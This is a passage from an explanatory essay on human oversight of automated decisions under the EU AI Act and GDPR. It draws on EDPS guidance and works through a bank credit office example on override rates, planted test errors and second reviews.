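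Employees were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without a proper check. Internal policies and performance targets rewarded the number of notices more than their accuracy. In the EDPS's view, the employees had the power and understanding to override the system, at least in theory. They did not meet the condition of fitting intentions, because management had directed their efforts towards output rather than protecting people from false debts.

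The EDPS traces the problem with employees' "intentions" to their targets rather than their character. An employee who wanted to check every notice would have fallen behind colleagues who did not. XAI would have helped little, because the system that caused what the EDPS calls widespread injustice was not a black box. The reason for a notice was easy to state: two income figures did not match.

### What Article 14 requires, and from when

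Under Article 14 of the AI Act, which the EDPS's *Human Oversight of the automated decision making process* quotes at length, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these must enable the people in charge of oversight to:

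- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The EDPS put "???!!!" after that exception in its slides.

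Sterz and colleagues find their first three conditions in this list but almost nothing about fitting intentions. Article 26 requires deployers to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but that does not fill the gap. A bank could provide all four and still reward its caseworkers for speed. An applicant could argue that such oversight is not "effective", but the Act does not define the word, so courts will have to define it.

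*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that Article 14 covers fundamental rights as well as accuracy, and asks whether an overseer is bound by the provider's idea of fairness. If people disagree about which outcome is fair, it is hard to prove that automation bias led the overseer to an unfair one.

Like Article 26, Article 14 is in the part of the Act that the Digital Omnibus postponed, so it will not apply to credit scoring until 2 December 2027.

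*Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) explains that official guidelines count human involvement as meaningful only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. The person should also consider information other than the system's output. If they merely sign off on that output, the decision is still automated and Article 22 of the GDPR still covers it.

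### Can a duty of oversight protect bad systems?

Ben Green, whose 2022 article criticises oversight rules for government algorithms, analysed 41 policy documents from around the world. According to Sterz and colleagues, he argues that such rules lack evidence that people can do the oversight expected of them, and that they may legitimise flawed systems. Suppose a bank's model often refuses reliable borrowers. If the bank assures a regulator that a caseworker checks every refusal, the regulator may worry less about the model. The bank then has less reason to repair it and can blame the caseworker if a mistake comes to light. Without a duty of oversight, the bank would have to defend the model itself.

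The EDPS accepts much of this. It warns that organisations may neglect testing because they expect people to catch the errors, and that oversight cannot make a system acceptable if it violates fundamental rights. For example, it would reject emotion recognition in recruitment outright. Levitina sees a risk of "compliance washing", in which organisations satisfy the rules without protecting anyone.

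One reply is that institutions can test whether their oversight works. Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which operators caught a system's errors. They also describe systems that produce a small set of answers, which very probably includes the right one, and leave a person to choose when there is more than one. This made decisions more accurate for some tasks. Levitina wants controllers to continually assess the people who intervene, instead of merely recording that they exist.

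Green could agree with all of this, since he wants evidence that people can oversee a system before any rule relies on them. His objection therefore applies mainly to untested oversight. But testing resolves it only if a bad result leads to changes. A bank that learns its caseworkers catch two out of ten mistakes and changes nothing has added a test to its list of safeguards without improving its oversight.

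A bank that designs and marks its own test also has an incentive to make it easy. The EDPS recommends independent audits and discusses Johann Laux's proposal for "institutionalised distrust". He wants organisations to justify using a system, rotate its supervisors, publish test results and answer to the courts. Laux cautions that this would not guarantee safe systems.

### The 2026 checklist in a credit office

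In May 2026, the EDPS turned its recommendations into a list of practical controls, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. It is a self-assessment tool for the EU institutions, and completing it does not prove compliance with the law. A bank could use it too, but there is little evidence on which controls work in lending. *Crediting humans*, a study of consumer credit, notes a lack of empirical understanding of the real conditions in which people and automated systems decide together. The figures below are therefore only illustrative.

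Suppose a credit office has five caseworkers and receives 200 applications a day, and a model proposes a decision on each. The office first has to specify what the caseworkers should prevent. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives a hiring example in which the risk is that software scoring recorded job interviews underrates applicants. The equivalent risk for the credit office is refusing people who would repay.

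The EDPS recommends a maximum workload for each shift and no other duties during oversight. If a careful review takes 12 minutes, each caseworker's 40 files take eight hours without a break. Limiting each caseworker to 30 files reduces this to six hours and leaves some time for difficult ones. But five caseworkers can then review only 150 files a day, so the bank must add two more or applicants must wait longer. Caseworkers should also read the file and note anything unusual before they see the score, so that it cannot influence what they look for.

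The EDPS wants organisations to record and analyse all overrides, but the override rate alone shows little about how well people review. Suppose a model is wrong in 50 of 1,000 files, and two caseworkers who review the same files each override it 50 times. One corrects all 50 mistakes, while the other corrects 5 and reverses 45 correct results. Both agree with the model 95 per cent of the time, but the first leaves no mistakes and the second leaves 90, more than the 50 that would remain without any review. An external audit found that Spanish police officers using VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, also agreed with it 95 per cent of the time, but that rate does not show whether they were exercising their own judgement.

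The bank also has to record the direction of each override. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers lenders who receive a warning when a model is unsure. It finds that the most troubling case is when a lender overrides an uncertain prediction of low risk and refuses the loan, because the lender's own bias can then affect the decision. The bank should therefore count how many approvals caseworkers turned into refusals, and compare the numbers between groups of applicants.

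Sterz and colleagues warn that keeping records can also backfire, because people who have to file a report after an override may stop overriding. The bank could avoid this by asking for a brief reason in a random sample of all decisions, including those where the caseworker agreed with the system.

The EDPS recommends regularly inserting anomalies to test operators, provided this harms nobody. Airports already do something similar by projecting fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage and immediately telling screeners whether they missed one. The bank could copy an old file and add the arrears of someone with the same name, or attach a hospital letter that the model cannot read. It should plant both wrong approvals and wrong refusals. If caseworkers catch 14 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be from about 46 to 88 per cent. With 70 of 100, the range narrows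 to about 60 to 79 per cent, so the bank should combine several months of results before drawing conclusions.

Together, planted errors and override rates are more informative than either is alone:

| Overrides | Planted errors caught | Likely meaning | What the bank should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Most | The model makes few mistakes of the kind tested | Continue, with regular checks |
| Few | Few | Nobody knows how good the model is | Repair the oversight before relying on it |
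| Many | Most | The caseworkers are correcting a poor model | Repair or withdraw the model |
| Many | Few | The caseworkers may be following their own preferences | Examine their reasons and retrain them |

The EDPS also recommends testing operators without the system from time to time. This would give the bank the comparison that the mammogram study lacked and show whether the caseworkers are losing their skills.

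For decisions with legal or other serious effects, the EDPS wants more than one person to review the case independently. If each reviewer misses 30 per cent of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, only 9 per cent of errors will get past both. But if both see the same misleading score, they may well miss the same errors, and the second review adds little. At a bank assessing loan applications, for example, the second caseworker should therefore decide without knowing the first one's decision. The bank also needs a procedure for disagreements, with a senior manager deciding if the caseworkers cannot agree. Because a second review doubles the work, the bank might reserve it for mortgages and other large loans. A second review would not correct a bias that both caseworkers have picked up from their employer.

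Applicants who appeal can report facts that neither the model nor the caseworker had, such as who owes the arrears on their record. The EDPS recommends making appeals accessible and using the feedback to improve the system. But people the bank wrongly approved will not appeal, and neither will many it wrongly refused. If the bank retrained its model only on successful appeals, it would learn mostly from applicants with the time and confidence to object. It therefore also has to examine a sample of uncontested decisions. The EDPS gives 10 per cent as an example and wants the sample to include both positive and negative decisions.

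Caseworkers who see the same mistake repeatedly need the power to stop the whole system, not just correct their own files. The EDPS calls this "stop-the-line" authority and adds that nobody should suffer reprisals for using it.

The EDPS also says that if a system needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm, an organisation should not put it into service until the organisation has dealt with the risks. The EDPS does not define "frequent". Suppose the bank tests its model on 1,000 past applications and the caseworkers rightly reverse 200 results. If they catch 70 per cent of mistakes, the model made about 286, and they missed 86. The caseworkers' checks are useful, but the bank should not launch the model and rely on them to keep correcting so many mistakes.
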